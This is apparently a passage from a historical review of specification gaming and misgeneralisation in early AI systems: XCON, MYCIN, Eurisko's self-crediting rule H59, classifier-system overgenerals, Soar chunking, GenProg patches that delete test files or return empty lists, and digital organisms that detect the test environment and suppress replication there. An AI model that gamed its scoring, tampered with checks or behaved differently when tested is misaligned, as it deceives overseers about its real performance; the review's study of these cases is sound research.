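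In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had over 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Digital kept launching new products, and each new part was outside XCON's domain until somebody wrote rules for it. XCON therefore faced continual distribution shift, which Digital dealt with by paying people to update the rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change.

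The difficulty came from how rules interacted, even when each was easy to understand. Suppose one rule puts any disk drive without a cabinet into the first cabinet with a free slot. An engineer then adds a rule that reserves the lowest slot for a heavy new drive whenever an order includes one. In some orders, an ordinary drive now ends up in a second cabinet and needs a longer cable, which triggers other rules about cables. The engineer was thinking about weight, and would have to know the cable rules to foresee this.

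The number of possible interactions between rules grows much faster than the number of rules. A program with 500 rules has about 125,000 pairs, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never affect each other, but an engineer who changes a rule has to know which ones do. This fits the argument of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, although XCON covered only one manufacturer's catalogue.

To fix this, Digital moved XCON to a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). RIME required developers to state which step of the job each rule belonged to and how the program should choose among competing rules, which is close to what Clancey had found missing from MYCIN. Digital's decision to make this change is evidence for the diagnostic claim, because people who could already read every rule still wanted more transparency so that they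 could predict what a change would do.

### Why these programs rarely gamed anything

These records contain many failures outside the systems' domains and hardly any specification gaming. An obvious explanation is that most expert systems did little or no searching or learning to maximise a score. MYCIN did not compare thousands of possible diagnoses by score, and it could not change its own rules to improve a score. XCON built each configuration step by step, and McDermott had designed it so that it seldom needed to go back and try alternatives. The Leeds program searched only in the trivial sense that it picked the most probable of seven diseases.

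The cholera prescription is one of the cases that come closest to being exceptions to this explanation, but it was misgeneralisation. MYCIN followed a rule that was right for many infections and wrong for this patient. The prescription resembles gaming because it achieves the goal of killing the bacteria while defeating the purpose of keeping the patient alive, but MYCIN did not find it by looking for an easy way to score well.

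MYCIN resembled an optimiser only when it chose drugs. It searched combinations of drugs for a small set that would cover all the likely organisms. Such a search could leave out a drug the patient needed. In the study by Yu and colleagues, MYCIN failed to get the approval of a majority of the experts in three of the ten cases, and each time it had prescribed penicillin where at least half of them chose two drugs. But in all ten cases, MYCIN's prescription would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. The disagreement was about how broadly to treat before the results came back, and many doctors would agree with MYCIN because unnecessary antibiotics also do harm. The short list of drugs and the sensible criterion left little opportunity for specification gaming.

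De Dombal's team judged the Leeds program mainly by its percentage of correct diagnoses, a proxy that a stronger optimiser could have exploited because it treats every mistake as equally bad. In 1971, 149 of the 304 patients had pain with no serious cause. A program that gave this diagnosis to everyone would have scored 49% and sent home all 85 people with appendicitis. In a clinic where 95% of patients had harmless pain, it would have scored 95%. The Leeds program did not do this, because the team filled its table by counting patients and did not search for the entries that would give the highest score.

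Some other statistical programs in the review by Rogers and colleagues did involve optimisation, since their makers chose the numbers that gave the fewest errors on a set of recorded patients. They are the best counterexample to the idea that early readable programs had no objective to maximise. Anyone could read the fitted numbers, but these partly reflected accidents in the records, much as in the optimiser's curse, so the programs did worse on the next set of patients. In one study of liver disease, the researcher removed half of the 140 facts recorded about each patient, and accuracy on new patients went up. This is more naturally called misgeneralisation, since the fault appeared only when the cases changed. It could also be called gaming, because the numbers satisfied the stated objective better than they served its purpose.

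Readability therefore does not explain why expert systems behaved well. Dantzig's diet program was at least as easy to read as MYCIN, but it searched for the highest score, while MYCIN mostly followed its specialists' advice.

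## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own readable rules

Doug Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976, years before he founded Cyc. Like MYCIN, it ran on readable rules, but it also wrote new rules, scored them and kept the ones that scored well. If search causes specification gaming, Eurisko should have gamed its scores even though people could read its rules.

Lenat's previous program, AM (short for Automated Mathematician), started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to explore. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept. AM made concepts by altering short programs in the language Lisp, and arrived at multiplication and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based on interviews with Lenat, reported that the share of good concepts later fell from 62.5% to under 10%.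 Lenat thought this happened because AM's heuristics were about sets, while AM was by then working on numbers. He decided that his next program should invent heuristics as well as concepts.

### Units, slots and Worth

Every concept in Eurisko was a unit, a record with named slots. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), printed the unit for a weapon in a war game, which included these slots:

| Slot | Entry | What it records |
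|---|---|---|
| Generalizations | Anything, Weapon | Broader concepts that include this one |
| InitialWorth | 500 | The starting value of Worth |
| Worth | 100 | How useful energy guns are on a ship, from 0 to 1000 |
| MyWorth | 400 | How useful the unit itself has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that created the unit |

A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for its conditions, its actions and its Worth. A heuristic that could edit units could therefore edit other heuristics, or itself. Eurisko picked the most promising task from a list, gathered the heuristics that might help and ran them. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. Afterwards it recorded each heuristic's running time and results.

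In one run, Eurisko detected that a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so it tried to make H12 more general by replacing an AND with an OR in the slot that tested whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which prohibited replacing AND with OR in a condition, became permanent.

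Eurisko could do this only because each slot held very little code. In early versions, a heuristic had two main slots, IF and THEN. Each could contain more than a page of Lisp, and altering that code almost always produced junk. Over six years, Lenat divided the code among dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each slot had a known purpose, so a change to its contents usually made sense.

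The new layout presumably also made the rules easier for people to read. If so, the same change that helped readers strengthened Eurisko's search, which is awkward for the view that readability reduces gaming.

### H59 takes the credit

To assign credit for its successes, Eurisko recorded which heuristics had helped to find each conjecture. Heuristics that contributed to valuable ones usually received a high Worth.

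One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but "could not understand at first" what made it so good. They monitored it as it ran and found that all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth.

Lenat's paper gives no formula for turning conjectures into credit, so suppose a rule's Worth is the average worth of the conjectures that name it. The numbers here are invented.

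| Rule | Worth of the conjectures that name it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 900, 300, 150 | 450 |
| Rule B | 950, 400, 150 | 500 |
| H59 | 900, 950 | 925 |

Rules A and B produced the conjectures, but their failures lower their scores. H59 has no failures because it adds its name to a conjecture only after the conjecture has turned out well. Under this formula, a rule that adds its name to other rules' best results will score higher than nearly every rule that produces results itself.

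This is a clear case of specification gaming. Lenat wanted useful heuristics, but he measured usefulness by a record that the heuristics could edit. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, calls such rules parasitic because they took over the criterion that scored them. Eurisko produced many rules, and one that happened to write its name in the right place received a high score. Johnson wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", but this suggests more intention than is needed to explain the result.

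Eurisko's readable rules did not prevent any of this, or even make Lenat suspicious at first. He noticed H59 because of its high score, which he took as good news. He had designed the language in which Eurisko wrote its rules, so he was probably its best-qualified reader, yet he still needed to watch H59 run. He may have had difficulty because he was looking for something clever. A line that adds a name to a list looks like ordinary bookkeeping, and a reader would see how it produces a high score only by also considering the scoring system.

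Lenat did find the cause, however, because the suspicious score belonged to a single named rule, which worked by writing its name where anyone could look. If the same trick were spread across the weights of a neural network, nobody could count on tracing it so easily.

### Why Lenat had to lock part of the program

Deleting H59 would have been easy, but Lenat found it much harder to prevent other rules of the same type, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add.

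If Lenat had written a check that removed a heuristic's name from any conjecture it had not helped to produce, Eurisko could have edited that check too. A heuristic that disabled the check and then added its name to every valuable conjecture would have scored better than one that left the check alone, so Eurisko's search would have favoured the heuristic that disabled it. Evolved programs have since tampered with their own tests in a similar way.

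Lenat eventually settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of Eurisko could not modify. He gave up little by doing this, because Eurisko's attempts to improve its control procedures, which he had originally stored as editable units, had always caused bugs.

The protected layer restricted access, so it would have worked just as well if nobody had been able to read the rules, although reading and monitoring H59 had shown Lenat what he needed to protect. Such a layer can stop a heuristic from falsifying the record of which heuristic made each discovery, but it cannot correct a bad standard for judging the discoveries. If Eurisko overrated some kind of trivial conjecture, a heuristic could still earn a high Worth by actually producing thousands of them.

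### Rules that were too sweeping

During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko created another heuristic, which was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem.

Lenat did not explain what had led Eurisko to this conclusion. If it had generalised from a run of bad heuristics, the rule was a misgeneralisation, since Eurisko also wrote some good ones. Anyone who read the rule could have predicted the damage, because it can be stated in one sentence. But Lenat attributed the rescue to luck. A reader can stop a destructive rule only by reading it before the program runs it, and Eurisko often ran unsupervised for many hours.

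Applying Eurisko to Lisp, the language of its own code, caused a slower kind of damage. Lisp has two tests for whether two things are the same. EQUAL compares their contents, while EQ only checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster. Two lists stored separately, each containing 1 and 2, are EQUAL but not EQ.

Eurisko applied a very general heuristic: if one function can often stand in for another and uses fewer resources, substitute it wherever possible. After comparing many examples, it conjectured correctly that things which are EQ are always EQUAL. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most were "downright bugs", because Lenat had been fairly careful to use EQUAL where he needed it.

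Eurisko also derived a new heuristic for Lisp from the general one: "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time". Lenat thought this was valid advice, and it is as worded, but the programmer still has to work out when the substitution is safe. A reader can see the leap from "often" to "wherever possible" in the general version. Eurisko later grouped EQ with another function that was fast but hazardous, which gave it a concept that would have served as a warning.

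A third example is a heuristic that was right for the wrong reason. Eurisko's simulated fleets kept losing when they carried energy guns, which cannot hit anything at long range. The program derived a heuristic that a weapon with no chance of hitting at one of the ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat considered this good advice but pointed out that the main problem was armour. Ships could carry enough of it to be invulnerable to energy guns, and almost all of Eurisko's ships did after the program discovered this. A reader who saw only the heuristic would have had no reason to think of armour. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the text left out the facts needed to judge when it applied.

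### The Traveller fleets

The simulated fleets were for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 ships. Players had to choose about 50 features for each ship, and the rules ran to over a hundred pages. Lenat had never played the game when he entered the 1981 national championship with a fleet that Eurisko had helped design.

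He typed in 146 units describing the game and a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, and looked for rules that explained which side had won. It used those rules to guide further changes. According to Johnson, it simulated some 10,000 battles.

Eurisko's final fleet, which won the tournament, had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left it ahead by 81 ships to 15. After four exchanges, it led by 46 ships to 1.

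Some of Eurisko's advantages came from quirks in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people on board to the next lower power of 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship, while a crew of 99 would have fallen to 10.

The game's designers had tried to find the best fleet with a linear program, the method Dantzig used for his diet. Their answer was about 20 giant ships, close to what most players brought. A linear program uses weighted sums, which cannot represent a rule under which two extra people save 90, but nobody knows whether this is why the designers' model missed Eurisko's design.

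The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, among other things, banned repairs during battle. Repairs had made one tiny, almost unhittable ship very valuable, because a losing fleet could withdraw behind that ship, make repairs and restart the battle. Eurisko still had a general heuristic from the year before, which recommended designs that were nearly but not quite extreme. Its new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

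Lenat did not consider this a failure, since his goal was "to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare". Eurisko did what he wanted, so by the definition used here it was not gaming its objective. The organisers wanted plausible space battles, so for them the fleets exploited a badly written specification. If a navy had used the same program and rules to design real ships, the 101-person crew would have been a clear case of specification gaming.

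The tournament also suggests that loopholes are hard, but not impossible, to find by reading the rules. The rulebooks were on sale in hobby shops, yet experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleets both years. However, the player who came second in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet.

### How much Lenat contributed

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after about every 12 hours of running. He deleted heuristics he thought were wrong or undesirable, and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He credited about 60% of the 1981 win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko produced the innovative designs, while he sometimes caught flawed rules that would have wasted a lot of computer time.

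*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a 1987 argument by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that Eurisko's practical success depended heavily on Lenat's outside judgement. This supports the diagnostic claim, because Lenat could remove bad rules each day only by reading them. It also means that nobody knows how often Eurisko would have gone wrong without him. The surviving heuristics had both a high Worth and Lenat's approval, and he probably removed many faulty ones that he never wrote about.

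### Doubts about the story and the recovered code

Nearly everything known about Eurisko's behaviour comes from Lenat. Johnson's version of the H59 story differs slightly from the paper's. In his version, the heuristic searches the pool of new concepts for the most valuable and puts its name on those. But Johnson also got the story from Lenat, so it is not independent confirmation. *EURISKO/AM review* (AllenRobert, 1984), a summary of the project posted online by a colleague in the field, also takes its results from Lenat's papers.

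The tournament wins are better documented. A Traveller magazine published the results of the 1981 competition and the full design of the fleet. This proves that a strange fleet won, but not how much of it Eurisko designed. Lenat was an outsider who beat dedicated players two years running, so he must have had powerful help, although a good battle simulator and his own judgement might have been enough.

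Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, which made people suspicious. A 2009 forum post, *lets reimplement eurisko*, complained that nobody had ever confirmed the results, as far as its author knew. It asked whether Eurisko might be like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. One commenter suspected it was closer to a "mechanical turk", a supposed machine with a person hidden inside.

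In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for file names from Lenat's doctoral thesis and found his old files in SAILDART, an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected them during his lifetime. White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files included AM, Eurisko and material for Traveller. Another user soon got Eurisko running with almost no changes. With seveno4's instructions in *EURISKO*, anyone can compile the program and start it on a modern computer that emulates the original Lisp system. The discussion *eurisko lives*, on a Traveller players' forum, reported that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later.

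The recovered program makes an outright hoax much less likely, but nobody seems to have published a report of finding H59 in the code or reproducing its behaviour. Even a careful search might fail, because Eurisko wrote H59 during a run and Lenat may not have saved it. A new run might not recreate it either, because it would lack Lenat's daily deletions and rewards, which changed what Eurisko later produced.

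The numbering of the heuristics slightly supports his account, if Lenat numbered them in order. He gave Eurisko 50 heuristics for mathematics at the start and later added H61, H62 and H63 by hand for Traveller, so H59 falls about where one of the first machine-made heuristics should.

The argument against the causal claim also doesn't require all of Lenat's story to be true. If Eurisko's rules could edit the list of discoverers, and a heuristic's Worth depended on that list, then a rule like H59 would have scored highly whether or not Eurisko ever wrote one. Someone could test this by adding such a rule to the recovered program by hand and checking whether its Worth rises.

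## Learning classifier systems and Soar: rules that were too general

Eurisko's rule H59 got its high score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. A rule can also score too highly when every record is accurate, because its average can be good even if it always fails in one situation. This was a persistent problem in learning classifier systems, which the computer scientist John Holland introduced in 1976. Like Eurisko, these systems generated their own readable rules, but they used a much simpler language and learned from numerical rewards.

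Holland wanted programs that would work outside a narrow domain, where hand-written rules like MYCIN's failed. In *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull and Kovacs quote a 1986 book in which Holland and his co-authors wrote that learning classifier systems could learn without the "brittleness" of most expert systems.

### How a classifier system learns

Each rule, or classifier, has a condition and an action. The condition is a short string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. If a robot has three sensors that detect walls to the left, ahead and to the right, the condition #10 matches whenever there is a wall ahead and none to the right. A sensible action would be to turn right. Anyone who knows what the sensors measure can read the rule.

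Each rule also has a strength, which estimates the reward that follows when the system uses that rule. In a simple version of the scheme, the system finds the rules that match the current situation and takes the action with the strongest backing. Every rule that specified this action passes a tenth of its strength to the rule that acted one step earlier and gains a tenth of any reward.

For example, a rule with a strength of 500 that earns a reward of 1,000 gives up 50 and gains 100, so its strength rises to 550. If the rule before it had a strength of 200, that rule gives up 20 and gains that 50, so its strength rises to 230. After many repetitions both strengths approach 1,000, although only the last rule earns a reward directly. *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* loosely compares this learning to the way animals come to value things they associate with food.

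A genetic algorithm creates new rules. From time to time it copies two strong rules, swaps parts of their conditions, occasionally changes a symbol at random, and replaces weak rules with the offspring. A rule's strength therefore affects both what the system does now and which rules it will have later.

### A rule that fails in every second case

A system faces two situations, A and B, equally often. In A, action 1 pays 1,000. In B, action 0 pays 100. Wrong actions pay nothing. These are four of the rules it might try:

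| Rule | Reward in A | Reward in B | Strength | Average error if the strength is used as a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| In A, take action 1 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 0 |
| In B, take action 0 | – | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| In B, take action 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In A, the system correctly takes action 1. In B, "always take action 1" has a strength of 500 and the correct rule has 100, so the system takes action 1 again and earns nothing. More experience does not help, because the strength of 500 already takes all the failures in B into account. The genetic algorithm makes the problem worse. If it picks parents in proportion to their strength, it copies the faulty rule five times as often as the correct rule for B, and the correct rule may disappear.

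Researchers call the faulty rule a strong overgeneral. The rule misgeneralises, since it applies an action that suits A to B, where that action is wrong. It also fits the definition of specification gaming, because the genetic algorithm searches for rules with a high average reward, which is only a proxy for being right wherever the rule applies. Someone who watched only the rewards might be satisfied, because the system averages 500 a turn and a perfect one would average 550.

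### When these rules arise

In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, the computer scientist Tim Kovacs worked out when these rules can arise. He calls them the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems and traces them to the reward function. In the example, the problem depends on the correct action paying 1,000 in A but only 100 in B. If both paid 1,000, "always take action 1" would still average 500, and the correct rule for B would beat it. The problem also depends on how often each situation occurs. With the original rewards, the faulty rule beats the correct rule for B only if A makes up more than 10% of cases, because below that its average falls under 100.

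This suggests that designers should give every correct action the same reward, but they may have good reasons not to, for instance if some decisions matter more than others. They also don't have full control over the value of an action in tasks with several steps. *Strength or Accuracy?*, also by Kovacs, argues that in any non-trivial task of this kind, the long-run value of a correct action differs from one situation to another.

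A maze illustrates why. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 1,000, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. The correct move is then worth 1,000 next to the exit and 387 ten steps away. Suppose also that turning left is correct at a junction next to the exit but wrong at one ten steps away, where it adds two steps and so is worth 314. If the two junctions come up equally often, the rule "always turn left" averages 657. That is more than the 387 for the correct rule at the distant junction, even though the designer specified only one reward.

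In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs wrote that strength-based systems had long been known to do badly on some relatively simple tasks. He attributed this to strong overgenerals and a related type, "fit" overgenerals, which reproduce too successfully. He had to simplify the system drastically to reach this conclusion, so his analysis shows the conditions under which such systems fail, but not how often they do.

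That history counts somewhat against the diagnostic claim. The rules were readable the whole time, and "always take action 1" is easy to understand, but a reader can't see the danger from its text alone. They have to compare the rule's strength with that of each competing rule in each situation, and a real system may have hundreds of rules.

### Selecting for accuracy instead of strength

In 1995 Stewart Wilson published XCS, a classifier system that breeds rules according to how accurately they predict their reward, regardless of the reward's size. The rules look the same as in earlier classifier systems, but each now carries a prediction, an estimate of the prediction's error, and a separate fitness that the genetic algorithm uses.

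In a common version of XCS, a rule whose average error is below 10 counts as fully accurate and scores 1. Otherwise, its score is 0.1 × (error / 10)⁻⁵. "Always take action 1" predicts 500 and is off by 500 every time, so it scores about one three-billionth. The other three rules in the table have no error and score 1. XCS then compares rules that recommend the same action in the same situation, and a rule's fitness depends on its share of their total score. The share for "Always take action 1" is almost zero both in A, where it is compared with "in A, take action 1", and in B, where it is compared with "in B, take action 1".

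XCS needs the rule "In B, take action 1", even though following it earns no reward. To choose an action, XCS averages the rules' predictions for each action, giving more weight to fitter rules. For action 1 in B, this rule's perfectly accurate prediction of 0 outweighs the faulty rule's prediction of 500, so the average is about 0. The average for action 0 is 100, so XCS takes action 0.

Narrow rules are the easiest to make accurate, so this scheme could have produced a separate rule for every tiny situation. Wilson avoided this by letting rules reproduce in the situations where they apply. Of two equally accurate rules, the broader one applies more often and so produces more offspring.

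Wilson tested XCS on puzzles called multiplexers. In the smallest, the input has six binary digits, and the first two determine which of the other four is the right answer. XCS learned to answer correctly and found rules that were as broad as possible without making mistakes. For example, the rule with the condition 000### answers 0 and covers 8 of the 64 possible inputs. XCS also learned near-optimal routes to food in a simulated grid world. Interest in classifier systems had faded by then, but it revived over the next two decades as researchers used XCS to solve several standard problems optimally and for data mining.

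The improvement cannot have come from transparency, because Wilson kept the rule language the same and changed only the criterion for selecting rules. *XCS's Strength-Based Twin* (Kovacs, 2002) compares XCS with a counterpart that selects rules by strength.

### What XCS does not fix

XCS measures a rule's accuracy relative to its competitors, so it rates an inaccurate rule highly if the rule has no competitors. If the population lacks "in B, take action 1", then "always take action 1" is the only rule recommending that action in B. It gets the whole share there, XCS predicts 500 for action 1, and the old mistake returns. Pier Luca Lanzi of the Politecnico di Milano, who credits Wilson with noticing the problem, warned that such rules may reproduce and reduce performance. In this small example, reproduction could also fix the problem, because a copy of the faulty rule might mutate into the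 missing "in B, take action 1".

Random rewards cause a different problem. A correct action that earns a reward of 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise has the same average reward and the same error as "always take action 1". XCS cannot use these two numbers alone to distinguish a good rule for an unpredictable situation from a rule that combines two predictable situations.

Accuracy also cannot help with situations that never came up in training. If XCS has been trained only on A, the rule "always take action 1" correctly predicts 1,000 every time. It applies as often as "in A, take action 1", so nothing in XCS favours the narrower rule, and the system may do the wrong thing when B first occurs. A person who knows B exists could read the rules and notice that one of them covers this untested situation, which is an advantage over a neural network.

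### Overgeneral chunks in Soar

Classifier systems acquired bad rules by breeding new rules from high-scoring ones. Soar, a general problem-solving program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, also acquired bad rules, but its rules did not compete for scores. Soar remains in use, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) describes its ninth version as still evolving after more than 30 years.

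Soar's knowledge consists of if-then rules. When they don't determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets itself a subgoal to resolve it. For example, if a robot's rules don't determine which of three doors leads towards the kitchen, it might simulate going through each one. Once Soar has an answer, a process called chunking turns the work into a new rule, or chunk. Soar traces back through its reasoning to find which facts about the original situation it used. Those facts become the chunk's conditions, and the answer becomes its action. The next time, the robot picks the door in one step. If its reasoning never used the colour of the carpet, that colour isn't one of the chunk's conditions, so the chunk still works after someone changes the carpet.

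This could save a lot of effort. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) describes a Soar program that did about a quarter of XCON's job of configuring computers. When the program repeated a task it had already solved, it needed 20 to 200 times fewer decisions.

But some chunks were too general. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell analysed the causes in 1986, and Steier and colleagues summarise their findings using the task of picking the highest number in a set. Soar compares one number at a time with the highest so far and stops when none are left. With the numbers 3, 8 and 5 (my example), it picks 8.

 

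The chunk can then amount to "if the set contains 3, 8 and 5, the highest number is 8". If the set is 3, 8, 5 and 12, the chunk's conditions still hold, and Soar wrongly answers 8.

The missing condition is that the set contains nothing else. Soar detected only that no more of its rules could fire, which describes its own progress and not the contents of the set. To write a correct chunk, it would have to determine why each of the other rules had failed to fire. Steier and colleagues thought this might be logically possible but would take far too much computation, and the resulting chunk could be slower than solving the problem afresh. Soar therefore left the reasons out. The same fault can arise whenever an answer depends on Soar having run out of options.

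### How later versions of Soar handle the problem

Chunking only adds rules, so it can't delete or change a faulty one. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting Soar's decisions instead of its long-term memory. Soar would learn further knowledge that led to a better decision, and the faulty rule would remain. This required no change to Soar's design, but it makes the rules harder to read, because someone who finds the faulty rule also has to find whatever overrides it.

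Later developers rebuilt chunking. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of Soar's manual, compares chunks that the older and newer versions learned from the same subtraction program. The older version's chunk applies only when 7 is subtracted from 0 and the next two digits to the left are 0 and then 5, as in 500 − 7. The newer version replaces those digits with variables but keeps the tests that made the reasoning valid, such as that the upper digit is smaller than the lower one. Without that test, the chunk would borrow from the next column even for 8 − 7. The older version needed 1,263 chunks for the program, and the newer one needs 8.

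According to the manual, chunks could also be incorrect because chunking ignored the rules for choosing between options. Soar's designers assumed that these rules would affect only how quickly it found an answer, but some programmers relied on them to make the answer correct. For example, suppose a robot can open a door with the handle, with a key or by force, and its programmer has marked force as the last resort. The robot tries the handle and the key, fails, and forces the door. A chunk that leaves out the order of preference could amount to "if the door is shut, force it". Soar can now trace back through the preferences that determined each choice and add the relevant conditions, which makes its chunks narrower.

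According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), the new method ensures that chunks are correct "relative to the reasoning in the substate" (the work on the subgoal). If that reasoning relied on a false belief, the chunk contains the same mistake. Soar also doesn't form chunks from decisions based on numerical preferences, because the same situation might lead to a different choice next time.

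A person could easily spot the fault in "if the door is shut, force it". But Soar adds each new chunk to its memory immediately, so the robot may use the rule before anyone has read it. The Soar manual lists commands for explaining and displaying chunks, and chunking is off by default.

Soar can also learn from rewards, by adjusting numbers attached to its rules. These numbers influence a choice only when Soar's other knowledge doesn't settle it, so a programmer can write a rule against collisions that no learned number will override. The introduction mentions that one could base a robot's reward on its distance from an object it should pick up, and adds that this could have "some issues". For instance, a robot that earned points at every step for being close to the object might earn more by waiting beside it than by picking it up. The rule against collisions would not prevent this, because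 the robot wouldn't collide with anything while it waited.

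## Genetic programming and automatic program repair

Classifier systems and Soar learned separate rules in restricted languages, whereas genetic programming breeds whole computer programs. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, credits the method to John Koza and describes it as a search through a space of programs. The computer starts with a population of mostly random programs, runs each one on test cases and scores its fitness, for example by counting the tests it passes. It then breeds the better programs much as a classifier system breeds rules, by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and occasionally changing a part at random (mutation).

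Suppose someone wants a program that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12, and they score each candidate by its total error.

| Program | Outputs for 1, 2 and 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x × x | 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| x + 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| x × (x + 1) | 2, 6, 12 | 0 |

The third program is a child of the other two. Crossover produced it by replacing the second x in the first program with the entire second program.

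The result is program text, which anyone who knows the language can read, but real evolved programs are much messier than this one. Feldt wrote that people generally find them difficult to read and cannot debug them in the ordinary way. One reason is that they fill up with code that does nothing. Random changes to that code are harmless, so programs with a lot of it tend to have offspring that still work.

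### Aircraft brakes and a number that rolled over

Robert Feldt wanted many different programs that could each stop an aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls how hard the drums brake. If several programs fail on different landings, a vote among them can be more reliable than any one of them. Teams of human programmers are expensive and tend to make the same mistakes, so Feldt evolved 80 programs and ran each on 10,000 test cases.

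*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when Feldt first tried to evolve programs to brake landing aircraft. The task looked hard, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, and they could stop even heavy bombers. Feldt suspected a bug in the evolutionary algorithm but found none, so he checked the simulator that scored the landings. It stored the force on the aircraft in a limited amount of memory, and a number that was too big rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and the pilot, a program that braked violently enough to overflow the calculation got a perfect score.

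This was specification gaming through a fault in the scoring system, because Feldt's stated aim, a gentle stop, was sound. He found the fault because the scores looked too good. He warns in the paper that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it scores every program, which makes it a single point of failure. A vote among 80 programs gives no protection if all 80 evolved to exploit the same overflow.

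### Empty lists and deleted files

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who work with simulated evolution for first-hand stories of surprising results, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Several are about GenProg, a system that Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009 to repair bugs automatically. A programmer gives GenProg a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg then deletes statements, or copies in statements from elsewhere in the same program, until it finds a version that passes every test. The change is called a patch.

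Most of these stories originally come from a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013). In one, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers in the wrong order. This is a vacuous pass like the ones IBM's engineers found in chip designs, except that a search produced it.

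In another case, the tests compared a program's output with a file that held the correct output. One evolved program deleted the file and output nothing, and the tests treated this as a match. Lehman and colleagues report that many other programs then got perfect scores because the file was missing for them too. The researchers inspected these programs and saw that they were still broken. Lehman and colleagues trace the story to a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer. Lenat had locked part of Eurisko to prevent this kind of tampering.

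GenProg's developers also set a limit on processor time to catch programs that never finish. Some evolved programs slept forever, which uses no processor time, so the limit didn't catch them.

The talk also describes a more ordinary case from GenProg's early days. A small web server had a security hole in the feature that lets visitors send data to a site. Weimer's team supplied five tests of behaviour that should stay the same, but none of them used this feature. GenProg closed the hole by removing the feature. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

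Some evolved programs did damage that had no obvious connection to their scores. One kind sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers GenProg was using, warned them that they looked like spammers. A person reading the tests would have had no reason to think of email. Klassen and colleagues studied side effects like these in planners.

Weimer advises people who write tests to ask whether a program that is empty, never stops or always crashes could pass. Asking about the empty program would have exposed the sorting loophole before GenProg ran, so people can predict some gaming by reading the specification. But they need to know what to look for, and Weimer's list came from failures that had already happened.

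### Digital organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. Organisms that perform certain tasks run their code faster, so they replicate faster. In research he published with Claus Wilke and others in 2001, Ofria wanted to see how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate. To isolate this adaptation, he had to stop them from evolving to replicate faster.

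According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria set the system to pause after every mutation and test the mutant in an isolated environment. If it replicated faster there than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise again. He eventually realised that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but replicated quickly elsewhere.

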